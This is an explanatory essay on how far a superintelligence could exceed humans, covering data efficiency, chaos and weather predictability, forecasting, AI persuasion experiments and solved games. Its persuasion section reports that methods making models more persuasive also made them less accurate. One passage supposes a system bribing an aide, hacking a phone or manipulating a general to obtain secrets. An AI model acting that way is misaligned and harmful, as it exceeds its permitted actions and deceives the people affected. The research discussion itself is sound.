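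Developers have had little reason to use data efficiently because they could usually find more, but that is changing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by only 3% a year, far more slowly than training computation. They looked for the lowest loss achievable with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. Their best method penalised overfitting much more heavily than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match it.

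That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. But in a test of the approach on models that continued training on mathematical text, an average of several models with 4 billion tokens beat the default method with 73 billion. A fivefold saving is less than one order of magnitude, while the gap between current models and children is four to six. If the comparison with children is even roughly right, learning methods can improve a lot before a shortage of text sets a firm limit.

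A system can also collect its own data. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could overcome a shortage of good text by training AI on its own interactions, in simulations and in the real world. A system can learn from simulated data how to make better use of rules that people already know. But if the simulator contains a mistake about physics or biology, only real-world measurements can correct it.

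## Chaos and how far ahead the physical world can be predicted

A reasoner that knew the laws of physics perfectly would still have to measure the present before it could predict the future, and no measurement is exact. A small measurement error stays small in some systems, such as the planets over a few centuries, but in chaotic systems it grows exponentially until the forecast is useless, even if nothing random happens.

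### The predictability horizon

A simple rule starts with a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7315926. At each step, it multiplies the number by ten and drops the digit in front of the decimal point, which gives 0.315926, then 0.15926, and so on. The rule involves no randomness, but every step makes an error ten times larger. Someone who knows only the first six digits can forecast five steps ahead but knows nothing about the result of the sixth. Knowing a seventh digit extends the forecast by one step.

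The Lyapunov exponent, λ, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is the average rate at which small errors grow. An initial error δ becomes about δe^(λt) after time t. In the digit example, λ is ln 10, or about 2.3 per step. A forecast fails when its error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the predictability horizon:

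T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, so that λ is 0.46 per day. Measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely adds ln 10 / 0.46, or five days, to the horizon. A hundredfold improvement adds ten days, and a millionfold improvement adds 30. If the extra precision came only from averaging more readings of the same kind, adding five days would take a hundred times as many readings, and adding 30 days would take a trillion times as many.

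A better mind could reduce δ by getting more out of the same instruments. It could not change λ, which depends on the atmosphere.

### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

Under the formula, each tenfold improvement adds only another five days, but there is no limit to how many days can be added. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that even this slow gain might not be possible for the atmosphere. Selz and Craig (2026) explain in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that he used a simplified model of turbulence, in which errors at small scales spread to larger ones.

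Air moves in swirls, or eddies, of every size, from storm systems thousands of kilometres wide down to gusts. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in forecasting them grow faster too. In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of an eddy's width cuts the time it takes to change by 37%.

Suppose errors in eddies half the size of the largest take five days to make the largest ones unpredictable. If instruments also measure those smaller eddies accurately, errors start in eddies half that size, which adds 3.15 days to the forecast. The next size adds 1.98 days, and the one after that 1.25. Measuring three sizes gives a horizon of 10.1 days, ten sizes give 13.4, and infinitely many give only 13.5. If small eddies were no faster than large ones, every size would add five days and there would be no limit, so the argument depends on how quickly eddies speed up as they get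 smaller.

Selz and Craig reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this stronger kind of unpredictability. The familiar figure of two weeks has a different origin. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. At that rate an error grows only sevenfold in two weeks, so the figure also depended on the size of the initial errors. Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter for real weather, as critics have pointed out and Lorenz himself later acknowledged. The model shows how a fixed limit could arise, but it is not a reliable way to estimate that limit.

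### Estimates from simulated weather

Better estimates come from twin experiments, in which researchers run a weather model twice from almost identical starting conditions and see how long the runs stay similar. In physics-based models, tiny differences grow first in storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the two runs have unrelated cloud patterns. The differences then spread outwards as waves, and after about two weeks they have changed even the largest weather systems.

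Fuqing Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2019 that cutting the error in today's starting conditions to a tenth of its current size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* estimates the possible gain at four or five days over the coming decades. Experiments with models that simulate individual storm clouds give slightly longer limits of 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Falko Judt, who ran some of these experiments, says in Hosansky's *Confronting the unpredictable* (2019) that for day-to-day weather "we're stuck with two to three weeks". Physics World reports one outlying estimate of around 129 days.

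Zhang and colleagues expect about the same gain from the first tenfold improvement as the simple formula gives. The two theories differ on later improvements. Selz and Craig report that the rapid growth of small errors dominates only when the initial error falls to about 10% of its present size. Initial errors have not yet fallen that far, so the steady improvement in forecasts over the past 50 years is not evidence against a fixed limit.

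### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim looked for starting conditions that would keep a forecast accurate for much longer. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They then repeated the process over longer and longer periods.

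The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, yet they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a subset of 61 forecasts that Vonich and Hakim adjusted over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33. They argue that if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions could give a skillful forecast for so long.

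Vonich and Hakim needed to know the future weather to find those conditions, so their method can't be used to forecast. Similarly, in the digit example, anyone who has watched 30 steps can write down a starting number that "predicts" all 30. Vonich and Hakim claim only that good starting conditions exist. Overfitting is a harder objection to answer. The method can adjust millions of numbers, and some of the changes may cancel GraphCast's mistakes instead of correcting the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state.

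Better starting conditions should also help other models. When Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather, a network built by Huawei, from their adjusted conditions, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The improvement was smaller partly because Pangu-Weather can't use all the adjusted data.

Vonich and Hakim weakened the case further in their next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each forecast. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. A close fit is therefore not enough to tell whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. In another test, they adjusted both but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's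 forecast. With this check, the new starting conditions alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31% on a standard measure, compared with 79% without it.

Giving GraphCast a separate correction for each day of the forecast raised the gain to 87% and left even more room for overfitting. Vonich and Hakim now say this makes it less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit on forecasting.

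### The missing butterfly effect

AI weather models also seem to lack the process that Lorenz described. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, reduced the errors in present-day starting conditions to a thousandth of their size. After three days, Pangu-Weather underestimated the spread between forecasts by five orders of magnitude compared with a physics-based model. Anyone relying on Pangu-Weather would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

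Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, errors grew rapidly at first, but this growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it disappeared when the same model ran on a different type of processor. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found similar problems in four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales as they should, but the models struggled to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors.

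This makes twin experiments with AI models an unreliable guide to the limit. It weakens Vonich and Hakim's result less, because they compared their forecasts with real weather.

Lacking the butterfly effect may even help AI models to forecast. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace its absence to training data that leave out small and fast processes. One version of Pangu-Weather moves forward 24 hours at a time, and another moves forward one hour at a time. The one-hour version shows error growth resembling the butterfly effect, but its forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

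They found the same pattern in a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained only on the slow variables forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on all the variables, and its errors grew at about an eighth of the rate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that such models learn the average effect of the small scales without also picking up the errors that arise at those scales. How fast a forecast's errors grow therefore depends partly on how much detail it includes.

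Their paper also cites an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records, whereas current models use about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day with weather like today's, so it applied only to that method, and better methods need far less data.

### Evidence that would settle the limit

The most convincing evidence for a longer limit would be forecasts that stayed accurate past three weeks using starting conditions chosen only from data available at the time. Nobody knows how to find such conditions. An easier test would be to put the conditions that Vonich and Hakim found into a physics-based model that simulates storm clouds, and compare the results with observations that were not used to find them. If most of the improvement in accuracy remained, the conditions would probably be closer to the true state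 of the atmosphere.

Reducing starting errors far below a tenth of their present size would settle whether Lorenz's argument holds for the real atmosphere. If it does, the gain from each further tenfold reduction would shrink towards zero instead of staying at about five days. Until someone can run this test, two to three weeks is the better-supported figure, because it comes from models that simulate the growth of small errors, and the main evidence against it may result from overfitting.

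If that figure is right, weather forecasting is unusually close to its limit. Forecasts are already useful nine or ten days ahead, so even a superintelligence could do little more than double that range.

### Heninger's argument

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) consider a mind with unlimited intelligence and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that chaos puts a low ceiling on some of its abilities. It can't predict a chaotic system for long, and it gains less from its intelligence if it can't plan using predictions.

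Heninger's example is pinball. Suppose the ball travels 10 cm between round bumpers, and the radii of the ball and a bumper add up to 5 cm. A ball that is one micrometre off course hits the bumper at a slightly different point and leaves at a slightly different angle, which puts it another four micrometres off by the time it reaches the next bumper. Each bounce multiplies the error by about five, so an error the width of an atom grows to more than 2 cm in 12 bounces. Quantum mechanics sets the smallest possible uncertainty, which is around 10^−17 metres for an 80-gram ball. An error that small would take about 22 bounces to grow as large, so knowing the ball's position ten million times more precisely adds only ten bounces.

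The argument is sound, but its scope is limited. Heninger and Johnson accept that machines could undoubtedly far outperform people on many tasks. In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that a capable system would make plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. There are at least three ways to make such plans.

**Predicting averages.** Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but it is easy to predict that the month will be warmer than January. Someone who watches 10,000 games of pinball can also estimate, to within about half a percentage point, how often the ball falls down a particular hole. Heninger and Johnson agree that averages can be predicted in simple chaotic systems, but point out that in others the averages shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. In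 those cases a superintelligence might still find patterns that people have missed, but it could not recover the information that chaos has destroyed.

**Steering.** Small corrections have large effects in a chaotic system, just as small errors do. Suppose a camera locates the ball on the pinball table to within 0.1 mm, and a magnet under the table can nudge it after every bounce. The error grows to about 0.5 mm at the next bounce, but never gets larger because the magnet corrects it each time. An ordinary camera is therefore enough to guide the ball through a thousand bounces, while predicting even 12 bounces in advance takes atomic precision.

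In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle. NASA had already exploited chaos in the 1980s, when it used small engine burns and five passes of the Moon to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet.

Steering a chaotic system requires frequent measurements and a way to act before the error grows too large. Both are possible on a pinball table, but controlling the weather would take instruments and machinery throughout the atmosphere. A disturbance as small as a butterfly's wingbeat may cause a storm, but using one to produce a particular storm would require a forecast that chaos rules out.

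**Building something more predictable.** An engineer who needs a ball to reach a particular hole can replace the bumpers with a sloping channel. The sides push the ball back towards the middle, so errors shrink and the Lyapunov exponent is negative. Computer chips correct errors in a similar way. Their electrons move erratically, but each logic gate turns a slightly wrong voltage back into a clean 0 or 1, so a chip can perform trillions of steps without small errors building up. Greenhouses and irrigation make a harvest depend less on the weather without requiring a better forecast.

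Much of engineering is this kind of work, and a superintelligence could presumably do much more of it than people have. But the work takes materials, energy and time, and it only helps with things the builder can enclose or redesign. A shipping company can build stronger ships, but they still have to cross an ocean whose storms it can't predict a month ahead.

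## Predicting and influencing people and societies

Unlike storms, people react to forecasts and sometimes try to mislead the forecaster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained humans are already about as good at predicting and persuading other people as anything could be. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that machines far outperform people at chess but expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. They think that in many other tasks most of the remaining error comes from chance, and that human performance is "essentially near" the limit this sets.

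"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some error is unavoidable, but that there is no reason to think the limit is at the human level. The best forecasters would have seemed to be professional pundits in 1980, talented amateurs in 2010, and teams of those amateurs in 2020. Each new record showed that the previous one was not the limit. But this history can't show how much further forecasting can improve, so the evidence for that has to come from tests.

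### How unavoidable error affects a score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the chance of an event is p, given everything that anyone could find out, a forecaster who answers q can expect a score of

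p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

No skill can reduce the first term, which is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance. A forecaster who answers 60% instead of 70% adds only 0.01 to that, so a real difference in judgement may barely show in the scores. Nobody can observe p, so a forecaster's average score doesn't reveal how much of it was unavoidable.

The size of the first term also depends on the information available. A child's exam result may look like chance to someone who has only a survey of the family, but much less so to the child's teacher.

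### Predicting individual lives

The best-known test of how well anyone can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge. Matthew Salganik and colleagues described it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Research teams received nearly 13,000 variables on each family, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including eviction, material hardship and the child's school grades. They then predicted the same outcomes for families whose results the organisers had withheld.

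Submissions from 160 teams used a wide range of machine-learning methods, and none predicted well. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect, the best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is 11% smaller than from guessing the average, and 0.05 means it is 2.5% smaller. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the winners.

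Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They divide the error into two parts. Irreducible error arises when families with identical records have different outcomes, because something happened after the records ended or the survey missed or mismeasured something important. Learning error arises when the method fails to find the pattern in the records, for example because there are too few families to learn from.

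A better mind could reduce the learning error, which may be large when there are three times as many variables as families. It could not reduce the remaining, "irreducible" error using this survey alone, but medical records, messages and bank statements would reveal some of what the survey missed. Still, no record of a nine-year-old's family shows that a parent's employer will close three years later. The challenge is therefore good evidence that lives are hard to predict six years ahead from surveys, but weaker evidence about a forecaster who can keep collecting data on the families.

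Short-term choices are easier to predict. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). For people it had not seen before, Centaur typically gave the option they chose a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models psychologists had built for each kind of experiment. It also predicted choices in experiments whose cover story or structure had changed. So human-designed theories had missed some predictable behaviour, even in simple tasks that psychologists had studied for decades. It is unclear how much further predictions could improve, because people often choose differently when they face the same problem twice.

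### AI against the best human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about events such as elections and wars. The human benchmark is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Human skill therefore varies a good deal, and ordinary forecasters, at least, are far below the limit.

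Until recently the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. The forecasting site Metaculus set a team of the best AI systems against a team of its professional forecasters in four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the professionals won every time, by between 9 and 20 points on a scale where zero is a tie, although the smallest gap could have been due to chance. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.081 in October 2025, and the best language model had 0.101.

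The gap then closed quickly. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference as large as the one between their scores would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. These results do not rule out a real difference in accuracy.

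Some ForecastBench questions come from regular statistics such as share prices, and suit a machine that can look up a lot of data. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters had led the best AI on the market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 50 is a coin-flip guess and 100 is perfect. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions too.

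On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. In the spring, a simpler system run by Metaculus had come 33rd out of 1,130.

There are several reasons not to read too much into this:

- **Old human forecasts.** The superforecasters on ForecastBench last made predictions in 2024, and the institute estimates how they would do on later questions. It accepts that the estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round for autumn 2026.
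- **No teamwork.** Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas discussion makes them more accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the point is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerned teams in particular.
- **Copied prices.** Entrants can see the market price when they answer a market question, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the results for August and found that no entrant reliably beat the price it was given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.
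- **Luck.** A tournament has a limited number of questions, and the more AIs enter, the likelier it is that one of them gets lucky. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such wins "exhibition results".

AI is therefore likely to match the best individual forecasters, but it has not been shown to surpass them. The human benchmark is also rising, since people can use AI themselves. In one experiment, people forecast 24–28% more accurately with help from a 2023 language model.

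### How much room is left

Forecasts can also be more accurate than market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market on a set of hard questions, but combining its forecasts with the market price gave more accurate results than the price alone. The AI's forecasts must have contained information that was missing from the price or weighted wrongly in it.

Daniel Reeves, a researcher who compared prediction markets with simple statistical models in 2010, suspects that there is little room left for better prediction. The markets did only 3% better than the models on sports and 6% better on film revenues. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a misleading example because leagues try to keep matches close, which is one purpose of salary caps and player drafts. On Metaculus, where most questions are about world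 affairs, professionals improve on a coin-flip guess by 0.13 Brier points, three times as much as the markets did in sport.

The same post makes rough guesses at the ceiling, on a scale that puts professional forecasters at 35 and perfect foresight at 100. Three analogies, including one with the progress of chess programs since they overtook people, give ceilings of 56, 65 and 85. In the post's example, a market puts the chance of an event at 50% when the event is in fact going to happen. Forecasters at those three levels would on average answer 54%, 56% and 62%.

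These are rough guesses by the post's own account, and an analogy with chess shows little about elections. Still, they illustrate how both sides could be partly right, since a machine could be far better than any person on a forecasting scale and still be unsure about most of what people want to know.

For now, AI's main advantage seems to be the amount it can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that an AI can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. This information is public but too tedious for people to collect, and there may be a lot more of it.

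AI has a worse record on questions about what would happen if someone did something, such as how a change of government would affect share prices, than on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found this gap to be significant about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared. Steering a society requires answers to such questions, but there is less feedback to learn from because only one of the alternatives ever happens.

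### Forecasts that change what they predict

Societies are subject to chaos, like the weather, since one illness or stray bullet can change the course of a war. Predicting them is also limited in ways that predicting the weather is not.

A public forecast can change the event it predicts. Suppose residents of a town avoid the beach when they expect a crowd, and when the forecast says a share x of them will go, a share 0.9 − 0.8x goes. If the forecast is 30%, 66% go, and if it is 70%, 34% go. Only a forecast of 50% comes true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast of this kind always exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the number announced. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people would respond to every possible announcement.

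Sometimes any public prediction will be wrong because people react to it. If all drivers take a certain road unless the radio predicts a jam there, then predicting a jam keeps the road clear and predicting a clear road causes a jam. Greater intelligence can't make either announcement correct, though a forecaster can still make a correct prediction by keeping it private.

In other cases, more than one forecast would be correct. If depositors trust a forecaster who announces that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if the forecaster announces that it will survive, it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so the forecaster cannot use accuracy to choose between them and is in effect deciding what happens to the bank.

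**Opponents who randomise.** In a game where one player hides a coin heads or tails up and the other guesses, a hider who decides by flipping the coin will lose half the time on average, whoever is guessing. A navy can choose patrol routes in the same way. This only works if the choice is random, and people who try to be random in their heads tend to fall into patterns. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built simple machines at Bell Labs that beat people at this game by learning their habits. Randomising also hides only the choice, so an opponent can still see which ships the navy has and prepare for all of the routes.

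**Private information.** A general who tells nobody about a planned attack leaves outsiders with only indirect clues, such as fuel deliveries or cancelled leave. A better mind could infer more from those clues, but it couldn't infer the date if none of them depends on it. If the general hasn't decided yet, the information may not exist anywhere. A system that could do more than observe might overcome these limits by bribing an aide, breaking into a phone or talking the general into revealing the plan, so the limits on prediction depend partly on the limits on influence.

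### How persuasion grows with model size

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led most of the large experiments on AI persuasion. The early ones seemed to support Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, he and his colleagues tested short political messages written by 24 language models of very different sizes on about 26,000 Americans. Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, and the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth as large. Most of their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which they already did nearly perfectly.

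*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) studied conversations instead of single messages, using 19 models and nearly 77,000 people. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect on people's opinions. At that rate, a million times as much computation would add fewer than ten points. Other changes mattered more. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of information. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

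### AI against champion debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, which neither earlier study did. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

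The human persuaders were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

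| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI outperformed the coached debaters by 4.1 points in the experiment that compared them directly. The best of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was four points below the AI average.

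The AI was probably more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number predicted persuasiveness very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

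Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people are slow, but hold that speed is irrelevant to most tasks outside games and a few others such as reactor control. This result shows that speed also matters a great deal in persuasion by text, but it gives no sign that AI has discovered arguments that a good debater would not think of.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The canvassers also worked by text, without the voice and presence they would have on a doorstep.

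Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers offered people a new £1 after about four and a half months and found no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

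### What may cap persuasion

Readers' limited attention may restrict how much more persuasive an AI can become. The average conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the AI wrote about 1,900 words in it. An adult reading 240 words a minute would need eight minutes to read them, so doubling the volume would leave no time to reply. If the AI's persuasive advantage comes from volume, it may already be writing nearly as much as a reader can absorb in one sitting. Further gains would have to come from choosing better claims or from talking for longer and more often. Outside a paid study, few people would spend even 14 minutes on a stranger's political argument. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches tends to vary much more than how persuasive it is.

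**Prior belief.** The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants who started out relatively unfavourable and 3.7 among those who started out favourable, probably in part because someone who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can move up by only ten points. Even among initial opponents, 48% ended up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. But many people have no strong view on these policies, and changing someone's religion or loyalty to their family would be much harder.

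People might learn to distrust arguments from machines and ignore them. So far, studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive, but distrust could grow if AI deceived people more often. People also trust a friend or family doctor more than a stranger, and the experiments compared the AI only with strangers.

Nobody argued the other side in these conversations. In an election, opposing parties would both use AI, and equally persuasive systems would partly cancel each other out. A large advantage over human persuaders would matter most where one side had much better AI, or where the target heard from only one side. Friends, news and everyday life also pull opinions back, which may be one reason the effects faded. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

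### Whether the results refute the claim

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, calls its predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". That is premature for forecasting. AI has probably caught up with the best individual forecasters, but nobody has shown that it beats a team of them using modern tools by a meaningful margin. AI caught up so quickly that the prediction looks much less safe than it did in 2025, but it could still hold if the limit on forecasting ability is just above the level of the best people.

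For persuasion, the experiments refute the general claim that trained people are close to the limit, at least in short text conversations between strangers. They raise the known limit by about four points on a 100-point scale, or roughly 40% more than the coached debaters achieved. They don't test the narrower prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to experiments in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate of their own accord. Giving away part of £1 is an even smaller sacrifice.

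A direct test would require persuading people to do something that seriously harms them, which no ethics committee would allow. Better evidence may come from fraud. If criminals using AI began to take much more money per victim than skilled human swindlers, it would be hard to argue that humans are near the limit in this kind of persuasion too.

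## How far above humans machines play games

Programs have worked out perfect play in some games, which shows how much room is left above the best people. In other games, we have good ways to measure how far the best machines are ahead of the best humans. Tests of election forecasting or argument can't show how much room is left, because nobody knows what a perfect forecast or a perfect argument would look like.

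### The value of a game

In a two-player game that has no dice or hidden cards and always ends after a limited number of moves, the rules determine the result of each final position, and one can work backwards from there. An earlier position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, and a draw otherwise. The value of the game is the result this procedure gives for the starting position, which is the result when neither side makes a mistake.

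No player can do better than a game's value against an opponent who makes no mistakes. If the value is a draw, even a superintelligence can't beat such an opponent. The value doesn't limit how often a player can beat opponents who do make mistakes, and two players who never lose may differ a lot in how many games they win.

Tic-tac-toe is a draw, and most adults can play it perfectly, so there is no room above humans at all.

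### Checkers and poker

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. *Checkers is solved* (2007) reported that perfect play leads to a draw, after dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. The proof didn't have to cover every position, because showing that one side can avoid losing requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

The best human checkers players were already close to this ceiling. Marion Tinsley, the strongest player in history, lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years. In 1992 he beat Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, by four wins to two with 33 draws. Science News reports that Chinook won the world championship in 1994 after Tinsley withdrew because of illness. But people still had things to learn about the game. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*,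 masters believed for 97 years that White would always win from a certain position, and Chinook refuted this in less than a second. Schaeffer says that no living person can beat the full program, but someone who played perfectly could still draw.

Poker players have to randomise because their cards are hidden, so the game's value is an average profit per hand. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues, also at Alberta, published a nearly perfect strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. Even an opponent who knew the strategy exactly could win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. Luck affects results so much more that a lifetime of play would not reliably reveal the difference, so researchers call the game essentially solved. An earlier Alberta program had narrowly beaten a group of professionals in 2008,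 but nobody has calculated how much a perfect opponent could win from a professional.

### Chess ratings and draws

Nobody has solved chess or Go, so researchers have to estimate the distance to perfect play. They usually use Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. If a draw counts as half a win, a 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76%.

Magnus Carlsen leads the International Chess Federation's December 2026 list with 2804 points and is the only player above 2800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*. ChessStats gives his peak as 2882, in May 2014. Chess programs, called engines, have separate rating lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the engine Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one variant of chess with rearranged pieces and 4093 in another, where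 the engine Reckless is slightly ahead with 4101.

Stockfish's lead of about a thousand points over Carlsen is only a rough figure, because the two Stockfish ratings differ by 264 points and neither is on the same scale as Carlsen's. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper about a program that taught itself chess, noted that people and computers had played too few official games against each other to link the two scales. If the gap were 1,025 points, Carlsen would draw about one game in 180 and lose the rest.

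Estimates of the rating of perfect play are rougher still. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared players' ratings with the average size of their mistakes, then extended the trend to zero mistakes and got a rating of around 3,600 for perfect play. The best engines are now rated higher than that on separate lists for engines, though they still lose games to one another.

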